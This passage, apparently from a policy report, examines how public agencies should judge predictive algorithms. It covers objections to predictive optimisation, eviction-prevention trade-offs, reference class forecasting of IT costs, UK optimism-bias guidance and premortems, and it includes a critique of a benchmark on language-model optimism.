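- A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a move to another city, which extra tutoring won't prevent.
- The recorded outcome may differ from what the agency cares about, as when arrests stand in for crime.
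- A model may judge people unlike those in its training data. One tool for pre-trial decisions drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, yet some courts using it had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in those data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, and a formula with two did almost as well.
- If two groups reoffend at different rates, a model whose risk scores mean the same for both groups can't also give them equal rates of false alarms.
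- People need explanations and appeals, which take staff time and use up some of the promised savings.
- People adapt to a score. One proposed formula for allocating kidneys favoured patients who stood to gain the most years of life, which gave people with kidney disease a reason to look after themselves less.

Wang and colleagues found some support for every objection in every system, but they rate it as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, including all seven for Velogica. They attribute the gaps in the evidence to secretive developers and a shortage of research. They also picked the eight systems for their importance and drew the objections from past controversies, so the results can't show how often an ordinary system fails.

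Wang and colleagues propose treating such systems as illegitimate by default. A system's developers and users would have to show that it does no harm, by answering 27 questions based on the seven objections. At present, campaigners have the burden of showing harm. The proposal would require stronger justification for a system that can send people to jail than for one that advertises holidays, and for a system that people can't avoid by going elsewhere. The suggested alternatives include simple published categories, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and providing enough of the scarce resource that nobody has to ration it.

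### The same objections to human rules

Most of these objections also apply to the people and rules that an algorithm would replace. A benefits officer who uses income to judge need also relies on an imperfect measure, and applicants can adapt to any published rule. The conflict between different kinds of fairness comes from the groups' different rates, so it constrains a judge as much as a model. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that COMPAS predicts no better than people with little or no legal expertise, but those people also predicted no better than COMPAS, so this evidence against it is less one-sided than it looks.

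Similar disputes have arisen about organisations in general. Jemielniak argues in *The Optimization Trap* that AI often makes decisions less rational even as it makes predictions more accurate. Przegalinska replies in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* that Jemielniak compares AI with an idealised picture of human judgment. Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, largely accepts this point for hiring. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan doubts that automated interviews work but says that traditional ones aren't very effective either.

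Wang and colleagues acknowledge that written rules are often crude and that agencies rarely test them. They reply that agencies could test them, and that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning. A tenant can check and dispute a three-line rule much more easily than a model with thousands of inputs. This is a good reason to prefer simple models, but it isn't an objection to prediction itself.

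Wang and colleagues' exchange with Jon Kleinberg and colleagues raises the same problem of comparison. Kleinberg's group argued that some policy problems need only a forecast, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only to know the chance of rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies within the year. They estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with others would prevent 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four in five of the patients made to wait would do so because of a wrong prediction. That proportion alone doesn't show that the policy is a bad one, because each postponed operation frees a place for someone at lower risk. Their stronger objection is that the risk of death doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from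 surgery.

It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, who hold the data and want the change. But if nobody has to justify the existing rule, a bad rule can survive simply because it came first. Allegheny County's queue, for example, would be hard to justify under the 27 questions. A fairer test would apply the same questions to the algorithm, the present practice and the simplest alternative. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this comparison when they say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

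### Value choices in the objective

Once a team has decided to build a system, it has to turn the goal into something a computer can work with. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, examine the three parts of this task. The objective function is the quantity that the system maximizes or minimizes, the decision variable is what the system may change, and the constraints are the limits it must respect. Specifying each part requires a judgment about whose interests count, even though the choice looks technical.

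In St. Louis, the objective was to find as many evictions as possible in a given time, so the simulated caseworkers went to large buildings. They visited 2,299 properties, compared with 11,460 under the neighbourhood rule, but about the same number of homes. Tenants in small buildings were less likely to get a visit, and Mashiat and colleagues warn that such a policy may leave some groups out.

Allegheny County's target had a similar effect. The team counted anyone who used homelessness services within 12 months, and past homelessness predicts this well. One of the best models found 55% of the people who became homeless again but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. Under the existing process, more than 80% of the people who received help in one group had never been homeless. Switching to the model would therefore move money from tenants who have never been homeless to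 tenants who have. That may be the right choice, but an elected official should make it openly. The team reported the problem and was considering separate models for these two kinds of tenant.

The other two parts, the decision variable and the constraint, can also hide choices. If the decision variable is which tenants to help, people may not ask whether the county should negotiate with landlords instead. If the constraint is 100 places, they may treat that limit as fixed, even though politicians set the budget. Laufer and colleagues also warn against ignoring other people's goals. For example, a landlord who learns that the county pays the rent arrears of tenants who are taken to court might file for eviction sooner.

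Leaving the objective vague doesn't avoid these choices. A caseworker without a formula still favours some tenants over others, only less visibly.

### What affected people will accept

The people who set the objective seldom live with the results, and they may misjudge what the people affected want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) tested this with welfare benefits in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*. They asked 987 Americans, a fifth of whom claimed benefits, whether they preferred a public servant or an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. People rated 36 combinations, in which the program cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks and made 5% to 30% more false rejections, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Half answered for themselves, and the others tried to answer as the other group would,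 claimants as non-claimants and vice versa.

Claimants' own answers were on average 5.9 points less favourable to the program than non-claimants'. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance by 6.4 points. This error was about as large as the real difference between the groups, so non-claimants seem to have assumed that claimants thought as they did. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by 4.8 points.

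A second study involved 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. This time Dong and colleagues paid a small bonus for each accurate guess. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' acceptance by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant or had once claimed other benefits.

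These are small differences on a 100-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. The studies tested members of the public, not officials, who may know claimants better or worse. But asking claimants directly takes little effort, and the results suggest that neither good intentions nor an incentive to be accurate is a substitute. Claimants' answers may also help decide whether to use an algorithm at all. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the UK participants still leaned slightly towards the human, averaging 45.4.

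### A housing office that wants to predict evictions

Suppose a housing office manages 10,000 tenancies and expects 300 evictions next year. A developer offers a model that flags 1,000 households, which would account for 200 of those evictions. If a caseworker's help prevents half of the evictions among the households that receive it, helping all 1,000 would prevent 100 evictions, which is the figure an optimistic proposal would use.

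But the office has caseworkers for only 100 households. If it picks them at random from the 1,000, it reaches 20 that are heading for eviction and prevents 10 evictions. To do better, it has to rank the households. Suppose 40 of the model's top 100 households are heading for eviction, compared with 30 on a simple list of the 100 households with the most weeks in arrears. The office then prevents 20 evictions a year with the model and 15 with the list, so using the model prevents five more.

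Even this gain depends on the help working equally well for everyone. If the 100 households the model ranks highest owe so much that help prevents only a quarter of their evictions, the office prevents 10. If the next 100 households include 30 facing eviction and help still works for half of those, the office would prevent 15 evictions by helping this group instead of the households most at risk.

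The office could also spend the money on more caseworkers. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out mathematical conditions under which better prediction is worth more or less than wider access to help. In this example, if 24 of the next 100 households on the arrears list would otherwise be evicted, a second team of caseworkers would prevent 12 more evictions, while the model would prevent five more. The better choice depends on what each option costs.

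Now suppose that a reminder letter to all 10,000 tenants prevents 8% of evictions, and that it works equally well for every group.

| Option | Evictions prevented |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers for 100 flagged households chosen at random | 10 |
| Caseworkers for the 100 longest in arrears | 15 |
| Caseworkers for the model's top 100 | 20 |
| Letter to everyone, no caseworkers | 24 |
| Letter, and caseworkers for the 100 longest in arrears | 38 |
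| Letter, and caseworkers for the model's top 100 | 42 |

The letter and the plain list together achieve about nine-tenths of what the office could achieve with the model.

It is uncertain whether a real letter would do so well. *Reducing rent arrears at Metropolitan Housing* (Fitzhugh, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of both prediction and reminders at one British landlord. The 20% of tenants whom the model rated riskiest included 60% of those who later fell into the most serious arrears, and the strongest predictor was simply time spent in arrears over the past year. In a randomised trial among tenants who paid weekly, a text message every Monday cut the share who fell into arrears from 57.2% to 51.6%. LOTI's *Tackling rent arrears with digital solutions in Wandsworth* describes a trial by Wandsworth Council in London, in which texts to tenants already in arrears reduced the need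 for formal warning letters by 23.5%. The texts worked especially well for debts of £200 or less.

The published results of these trials cover arrears, not evictions, and Fitzhugh and colleagues expect reminders to do little for tenants who can't afford the rent. Evidence from later in the process is weaker. In *From Policy to Practice*, Von Geldern (2026) randomised 712 eviction hearings in Washington state and sent half the households a postcard about free legal help. More of the households sent the postcard attended their hearings, but the effects on case outcomes were not statistically significant. J-PAL's *The Effect of Text Message Reminders on Failure to Appear in Court* reports that texts in a California trial helped defendants with homes keep their court dates but had no effect on homeless defendants.

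If the letter prevents only 1% of evictions, it saves three households, and the choice between the list and the model matters more. The office can find out cheaply by sending the letter to a random half of its tenants. It would have to judge the result mainly by arrears, because about 150 evictions are expected in each half and a difference of 12 could easily be chance. It should run this trial before it commissions a model. If the letter works, some tenants who used to fall behind because they forgot will pay on time, but a model trained on the old records would still flag them.

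## Estimating costs and benefits from past projects

An algorithm that suits its goal can still cost more than it is worth. Reference class forecasting takes an outside view of its costs and benefits by estimating them from similar past projects.

### How the method works

Suppose a team estimates that a tool for sorting incoming cases will cost £3m. The agency can check the figure in four steps.

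1. Choose the class. The agency lists finished projects that resemble this one, with each team's estimate at approval and the final cost. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which concerns a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 projects as the usual minimum. Suppose the agency finds 20.
2. Obtain the distribution of outcomes. The agency divides each final cost by its estimate and puts the results in order. Here, half of the projects cost no more than 1.1 times the estimate, 16 cost no more than 1.6 times, and the worst cost six times. The average is 1.54.
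3. Place the new project in the distribution. The agency asks whether it is riskier or safer than the others, and why.
4. Adjust the estimate. If the project is typical of its class, a budget of £3.3m has about an even chance of being enough, and £4.8m has about a four-in-five chance.

Planners call the percentage added to a cost estimate an uplift. For railways, Flyvbjerg's data imply an uplift of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a nine-in-ten chance.

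Optimism can return at the third step, since most teams can think of reasons why their project is safer than the rest. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version of the method that ends by correcting the team's own estimate. The correction depends on r, the correlation between such estimates and actual results in the past:

corrected ratio = class average + r × (team's ratio − class average)

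If the team expects to hit its estimate exactly, its ratio is 1.0. With an r of 0.3, the corrected ratio is 1.54 + 0.3 × (1.0 − 1.54), or about 1.38, and the forecast becomes £4.1m. If past teams could not predict how they would compare with the class, r is 0 and the forecast is the class average, £4.6m. The method also widens the team's range to match the spread of the class, as *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains.

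### Evidence that it improves forecasts

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 107 major projects in the UK, which made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003, and in the US, which did not. The average UK cost overrun was 38% before the change and 5% after it. UK projects also exceeded their target probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while US projects fell short of theirs by 17%.

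The comparison has a weak baseline because the government no longer held the records of the earlier UK projects. Park instead took the 38% from a 2002 review by the consultancy Mott MacDonald for the Treasury. A smaller overrun also doesn't mean a cheaper project. If a sponsor estimates £100m and spends £138m, the overrun is 38%. If the sponsor first raises the estimate to £138m and spends the same amount, there is no overrun. The second estimate is more accurate, which is what the method is meant to achieve.

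*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results, with some clear exceptions. For public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but other statistical methods did better once detailed estimates existed. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing reason to adopt it, because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. A long case study of a Danish megaproject found that the method didn't improve the estimates, and attributed this to the politics around them.

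Better forecasts don't always lead to better decisions, either. One of the reviewed studies applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have stopped some projects that lost money, but it would also have stopped some that were worth building, and the portfolio would have done no better overall. A sponsor who applies a large uplift to every proposal will probably reject some good ones.

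Most of this evidence concerns construction costs. A 2017 review that Cantarelli and colleagues cite found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. Evidence on benefits is even scarcer. Park notes that the UK's Department for Transport applied the method only to costs, although the Treasury's requirement also covered duration and benefits.

People can also game the method. A sponsor who knows that an uplift is coming can submit a lower estimate to offset it, and a team with a generous budget may simply spend it. Flyvbjerg had doubted that the method would help against strategic misrepresentation, but Kahneman told Park that it should, provided an independent body does the check.

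### The long tail of IT projects

For IT projects, the average overrun is a poor summary of the risk. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what was estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In the public sector, the median project also matched its estimate, and the average was 2.1 times the estimate.

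A minority of projects with very large overruns causes the gap. In the worst case, a small software customisation budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Their best fit covers the 495 projects, about 11% of the total, that cost more than twice their estimate. Among these, the chance that a project cost more than x times its estimate, for any x above 2, is (x/2) to the power of −1.3.

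| Final cost as a multiple of the estimate | Share of all projects above it, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.5% |

Overruns beyond tenfold were even more common in the data than the curve implies. On the same curve, projects that more than double their estimates cost 8.7 times the estimate on average. These projects are 10.6% of the total, so they contribute about 0.9 to the overall average of 1.8, or half of it.

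This pattern looks closer to overconfidence than to optimism shared by every team. The teams mostly estimated the most likely cost, and those estimates were about right. But the most likely cost was well below the average cost, as with the Swedish roads and railways, and the teams failed to convey how bad the bad cases could be.

A small reference class will probably also miss the tail. For the agency with 20 past projects, leaving out the one that cost six times its estimate lowers the class average from 1.54 to 1.31 and the forecast from £4.6m to £3.9m, but the median stays at 1.1. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore recommend reporting medians and quartiles instead of averages and standard deviations. They also conclude that the average IT overrun "does not exist", because in part of the tail the fitted curve is so flat that the average would keep growing with the sample. That conclusion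 depends on where the curve starts, since the curve that fits the largest number of large overruns does have an average.

Actual results may be worse than those in the data. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached agreed to take part, and firms that track and share their costs are probably better run than most. The data also leave out cancelled projects.

No sponsor can afford a contingency that covers a twentyfold overrun, so the alternative is to look for possible causes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect connections between components, and tested this by simulating a system with 300 parts. About half of the parts had no connections, most of the others had a few, one had 25 and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a random part went over budget and passed its overrun to every part that depended on it. The distribution of total costs had a tail much like the one in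 the real data. This shows only that connections could produce the pattern, and they took the simulation's largest possible overrun from the real data. An approver can still usefully ask which component would hold up the most others if it failed. In an algorithmic system, that is often the feed of records from an older database.

### Choosing a class for a new technology

The method works only if the past projects resemble the new one. One study in Cantarelli and colleagues' review found that it beat rival techniques only when the similarity was high. But each extra criterion for similarity leaves fewer projects to compare. "IT projects" covers thousands of cases with little in common, while "language models that sort benefit claims" may cover three. A study of 52 projects found that forecasts became more accurate as researchers matched more characteristics, but less reliable as the number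 of matching projects fell.

Flyvbjerg concedes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) that comparable past projects are harder to choose when the technology is new. He also argues that unfamiliar projects gain most from the outside view, because their planners have the least experience to restrain their optimism. If both claims are true, the outside view is hardest to apply to the projects it would help most.

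Planners of fusion power plants face an extreme version of the problem, since nobody has built one. One proposal in the review is to use projects from other industries that were similarly new and complex. An agency buying an AI system could likewise look at earlier first-of-a-kind government software, whatever technology it used. Overruns in the IT data did not change significantly over 13 years, even though the technology changed a great deal. That gives some reason to think older projects remain informative about cost, though the data end in 2014.

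Dividing the project into parts also helps. The model may be new, but buying software, cleaning old records, connecting databases and training staff are not, and the agency probably has figures for all of them. In its guidance, the Treasury tells appraisers to treat software development and outsourced services within a larger project as separate projects. The agency can then use a reference class for each familiar part and keep a wide range of estimates for the new one.

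Whoever picks the reference class can influence the forecast. For example, a team that wants approval can leave out failed projects as "not really comparable". It is safer to write down the criteria first, then gather every project that meets them, and only then look at the costs. If two reasonable classes give very different forecasts, the approver should see both.

### What the UK rules require

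The *Green Book* (2026) is the UK government's guide to judging spending proposals, and departments must follow it when they plan to spend significant sums. The February 2026 edition requires teams to adjust explicitly for optimism bias at the start of an appraisal, by raising their estimates of cost and duration and lowering their estimates of benefits. The size of the adjustment should come from the organisation's own past forecast errors or those of similar bodies, which amounts to reference class forecasting. An organisation without such evidence can use generic percentages. As the plan develops, the team may reduce the adjustment in proportion to the risks it has prevented, but it must add the cost of preventing them.

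Some public bodies have collected their own evidence. Homes England, the government's housing agency, commissioned a reference class study of its costs. The Department for Transport's *peer review of optimism bias research report* describes research that compared estimated costs, time and benefits with the actual results.

Digital teams without such evidence have a ready-made starting point in the Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework* (2026). The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets guidance for the government's digital projects, tells them to begin by cutting benefits by 54% and raising costs by 200%. They then divide the risk among contributory factors, such as an inadequate business case or a weak contractor, with weights that add up to 100%. Each factor gets a mitigation score from 0 (the team has done nothing about it) to 1 (the team has dealt with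 it fully). The adjustment that remains is:

starting percentage × (1 − sum of each weight × its score)

For example, if a weak contractor accounts for 4% of the cost adjustment and the team scores its mitigation of that risk at 0.8, the adjustment falls by 3.2%, from 200% to 193.6%. In GDS's example, mitigation scores bring the adjustments down to 7% for benefits and 28.6% for costs.

### How the scores decide the result

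A system with claimed benefits of £10m and costs of £3m, both in present value (future sums count for less than present ones), has a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3. The full adjustment reduces the benefits to £4.6m and raises the costs to £9m, for a ratio of 0.51. With the percentages from GDS's example, the benefits are £9.3m, the costs are £3.86m and the ratio is 2.4.

The same proposal can therefore lose about half of every pound spent or return more than two pounds, depending on the mitigation scores. The table shows the results in between, assuming the team gives itself the same overall score for benefits and costs.

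| Share of risk scored as mitigated | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4.6m | £9.0m | 0.51 |
| 25% | £5.95m | £7.5m | 0.79 |
| 50% | £7.3m | £6.0m | 1.22 |
| 75% | £8.65m | £4.5m | 1.92 |
| GDS's example (about 87% for benefits, 86% for costs) | £9.3m | £3.86m | 2.41 |
| All | £10.0m | £3.0m | 3.33 |

The benefit-cost ratio rises above 1 when the team claims to have dealt with about 39% of the risk. The *Green Book* tells appraisers not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio falls below some threshold, because benefits that can't be priced may justify it. But few approvers would treat a proposal with a ratio of 0.51 the same as one with a ratio of 2.4.

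A team that believes in its project will tend to score itself generously, which can bring back the optimism that the adjustment was meant to remove. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, the older document from which GDS takes its percentages, guards against this by requiring "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation and saying that someone independent should verify it before the team reduces the adjustment. GDS asks teams to justify their scores and refers them to the Treasury's guidance, but its own instructions don't repeat the call for independent checks, so approvers should insist on them.

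The two documents also illustrate very different amounts of mitigation. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital at an early stage of planning, dealing with five risks reduces the adjustment from 51% to 39%, a cut of about 24%. GDS's example removes about 86%. A large reduction can be legitimate late in a project, because the Treasury expects projects to approach the low end of its range by the time they award the contract. But the Treasury also says that its "upper bound" percentages are the average overrun in past projects at the outline stage, not the worst case, so a team that claims to have removed 86% of the adjustment is claiming to be far better than average.

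Nobody has established how much a given safeguard should reduce an uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues found no statistical basis for the reduction and ask how a team could know it had mitigated the risks enough. The IT data allow a rough check. Public sector projects, nearly all of them American, cost 2.1 times their estimates on average, even though the estimates came from the final business case. At that average, the £3m system would cost £6.3m, and with benefits of £9.3m its benefit-cost ratio would be about 1.5. About half of such projects would cost £3m or less, but a department that funds many of them will pay about the average per project.

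### The 54% is a figure for delay

The 54% cut to benefits appears to be a mistake. In the Treasury's table, the row for equipment and software development gives 200% for capital expenditure and 54% for "works duration", the time a project takes to build. The table has no column for benefits. According to the guidance, Mott MacDonald, whose study supplied the percentages, had too little data to recommend any figure for benefits. The web page for the guidance, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), also describes the percentages as uplifts for cost and time.

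One of the weights supports the same conclusion. GDS says that the degree of innovation makes up 20% of the upper bound, but in the Treasury's table 20% is its weight for duration, and its weight for cost is 17%.

A delay reduces benefits much less than a 54% cut does. Suppose the £10m of benefits consists of £1m a year for ten years, after a build that should take one year. If the build takes 54% longer, the system starts about six and a half months late. If the end date is fixed, the delay loses about £0.54m of benefits, or 5%, ignoring discounting. With costs still at £9m, the benefit-cost ratio is 1.05, compared with 0.51 if benefits are cut by 54%.

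The 1.05 isn't a sound forecast either, because it assumes the system will deliver everything the team promised once it is running. The Treasury's fallback is to calculate a switching value, the point at which the decision would change. If the system costs £9m, it loses money once its benefits fall more than 10% short of £10m. At a cost of £3.86m, the margin is 61%. The approver then has to judge how likely such a shortfall is, ideally from what similar systems have delivered.

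The guide's 54% adjustment to benefits is only a starting point, and teams can reduce it to 7% by mitigating the wrong risks. The Treasury's factors explain why projects run late. Hiring a better contractor may get a model finished on time, but it won't make caseworkers act on the predictions or make the help they offer effective. The benefits figure may therefore be too high after mitigation, even if the initial adjustment was too strict.

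### The £6.3bn estimate for AI

The same framework contains a forecast of what AI could save the civil service. GDS had a language model identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 job descriptions and score each one on how far current AI tools could automate it or help with it. The version GDS has published for departments uses scores from 0 to 1. GDS put the potential savings at £6.3bn a year, made up of £1.1bn in lower costs and £5.2bn in higher productivity.

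One figure needs correcting or explaining. GDS equates the £5.2bn with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. If the 5.2 million were hours per week, an hour would be worth a more plausible £20 or so, but the framework doesn't say this.

The full £6.3bn is also large, at about 30% of the pay bill. GDS describes the £1.1bn as 5.3% of estimated salary spending, which implies a pay bill of about £21bn. GDS reports that staff in its own trial of Microsoft Copilot saved 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The estimate covers many more tools than Copilot, so the two percentages needn't match, but a department using the higher one would have to explain the difference.

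The £6.3bn estimate is an inside view of the whole civil service. It adds up tasks that AI could do, but the savings depend on staff using the tools, spending less time checking the output than they gain, and putting the spare time to use. GDS does call the savings "potential", and it tells teams to test their assumptions, for example by comparing a 30% cut in the time a task takes with a 15% cut, which would halve the benefit.

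GDS offers the framework's case studies as examples of success, so they don't supply the missing outside view. For instance, the claim that a chatbot cut calls to Telford and Wrekin Council by 35% comes from a case study on the website of the AI company ICS.AI. A reference class should also include councils whose chatbots changed nothing. Results also vary widely between users. In one study that GDS cites, customer support staff handled 14% more inquiries an hour with an AI tool, but the gain was 34% for the least skilled and close to nothing for the most skilled.

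### Whether language models are optimistic forecasters

Using a language model to score the tasks may introduce a bias of its own. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for one by asking 16 models from eight developers about 60 situations, such as a student taking an exam or a founder starting a business. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama scored the difference as follows:

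skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

Fourteen models had a positive (optimistic) skew, ranging from 4.2 points for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Two of Anthropic's models had a negative (pessimistic) skew, −5.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores don't measure optimism, however. The formula simplifies to the probability of success plus the probability of failure, minus 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that answers 70% for success and 40% for failure has a skew of +10, and so does a model that reverses those answers. A model that greatly overrates success still scores zero if its two answers add up to 100%, such as 95% and 5%.

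OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini was one of the most "optimistic" models, with a skew of 13.1, but its estimates averaged 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. It overstated whichever outcome it was asked about, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as joint inflation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.4% for success and 48.9% for failure, which leans towards failure. But the situations were invented and have no true answers, so nobody can say whether that lean is a bias. The study has no human comparison either.

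Its other results bear more directly on the £6.3bn because they show how easily a model's estimates move. Adding one sentence of good or bad background made a difference of 20.5 points to GPT-5.4's average estimate and 25.8 points to Claude Sonnet's. In a small pilot, all seven models skewed positive when rating the importance of opportunities and risks, but six skewed negative when rating how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its estimates by only 3.6 points. When the question stated the true rate, every model repeated it correctly, so a model can use an outside view if someone supplies the number.

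Nobody in the study scored job tasks, so the results can't show whether £6.3bn is too high or too low, but they suggest some inexpensive tests. GDS could ask the model how much of each task AI can't do, and see whether the two scores add up to 1. It could also reword the job descriptions without changing the work, or repeat the exercise with another developer's model. If the total changes by billions, departments should not put it in a business case. Timing a few hundred of the tasks with and without AI would be better still, because it would measure the time saved in practice and give the model real figures to start from.

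## Getting objections to the plan heard

A sponsor can learn from past projects how often similar plans fail, but not what is wrong with this one. Someone on the team may know and say nothing. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a military project to give new algorithms to air campaign planners. One team member was silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, but when the leader later asked everyone to imagine that the project had failed, that member pointed out that one algorithm wouldn't fit easily on some of the laptops in use, so the software would take hours to run. The developers had already written a shortcut that avoided the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it.

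A general invitation to comment may not bring out objections. McDermott (2023) describes taking a class in which the psychologist Klein let participants read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. Four procedures are meant to overcome this silence by making criticism part of the task: the premortem, considering the opposite, the devil's advocate and the red team.

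### How a premortem works

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who describe the method for government strategy, place it after the team has drafted the plan and before the launch. Sookocheff's *The Premortem* describes a version, popularised by Kahneman, that takes place just before the organisation formally commits to the plan. For an algorithmic system, that usually means before anyone signs the contract. The participants are people who know the plan. The Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis* allows about an hour and recommends a strong facilitator.

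1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that it is a year later and the plan has failed completely.
3. Each person spends five to ten minutes alone writing down reasons, including any that would normally seem impolite.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In Miller and Rosenblum's version, the participants also judge which failures are likely and suggest changes.

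Everyone writes a list of reasons before anyone speaks, so the manager's opening reason can't easily steer the others. That opening reason also shows them that criticism is allowed.

The choice of participants limits what a premortem can find. McKinsey Quarterly describes a premortem for an advanced-analytics system. The biggest worries were organisational, such as getting senior sign-off and persuading people to learn a new system. Those may have been the right worries, but a group of managers is unlikely to know, for example, that half the staff leave a field in the database blank, so the session should include someone who enters the data.

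### What the experiments measured

Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He credits this to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they didn't assess whether the reasons were correct or how good they were. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined an outcome as certain than when they considered that it might happen. A team that would have listed ten risks might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could be worthless.

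Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole procedure in 2010. According to their abstract in ISCRAM's *Book of Abstracts* (the proceedings of a conference on crisis management), 178 people evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. One group did a premortem, a second critiqued the plan, a third listed its pros and cons, a fourth listed only its cons, and a fifth served as a baseline. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than any other method, and Collins puts the effect at about twice that of either kind of list.

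Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect when 53 students evaluated a plan for handling a security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, premortems done alone and in groups did not differ significantly in their effect on confidence, but the sample was too small to show that they work equally well.

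Lower confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high. If a team goes from 80% sure of success to 60%, its forecast gets better if the true chance is 55% and worse if it is 85%. These experiments measured people's ratings, so they can't show whether the forecasts got better or worse.

Two other studies come closer to measuring whether plans improve. In 2016, Gallop and colleagues gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. They worked in teams of four to six, some using a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. Collins reports that a panel of senior academics independently judged the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had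 missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. However, there were only about 20 teams, and nobody built the fuse to test their changes.

*Premortem light* (2016) reports a test in which teams did carry out their plans. Forty-eight officer cadets at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. They used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the rest. They made better plans and significantly fewer errors with the premortem, and took no more time overall. This is the best evidence here that the method improves results as well as lists of possible problems. However, the field challenges were very different from building an algorithmic system, whose faults may take a year to appear.

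*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the least encouraging results, from three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did them blamed more of their imagined failures on causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. These were individuals working on their own predictions and goals, so a project team might behave differently. A facilitator can still guard against this tendency to blame outside causes by asking what the team itself did, or failed to do, that caused the failure.

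### Considering the opposite

One person can use the "consider the opposite" technique in a few minutes, whenever new evidence arrives. Hallsworth and colleagues suggest asking whether you would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They say this leads people to assess the evidence more objectively.

Suppose a supplier tests its tool with 12 caseworkers and reports that they worked 15% faster. The sponsor should imagine that the same test had found them 15% slower. If the sponsor would then object that 12 people were too few, or that the supplier had picked an unusual office, the same objection applies to the good result. This method works best on existing evidence, while people in a premortem can raise problems that nobody has studied.

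Asking people for too many reasons a plan might fail may backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. The effect of listing them depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may take the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. Klein's instruction to write down every possible reason could have this effect on a team that runs out of ideas, so it may be safer to ask each person for the three most likely reasons.

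### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

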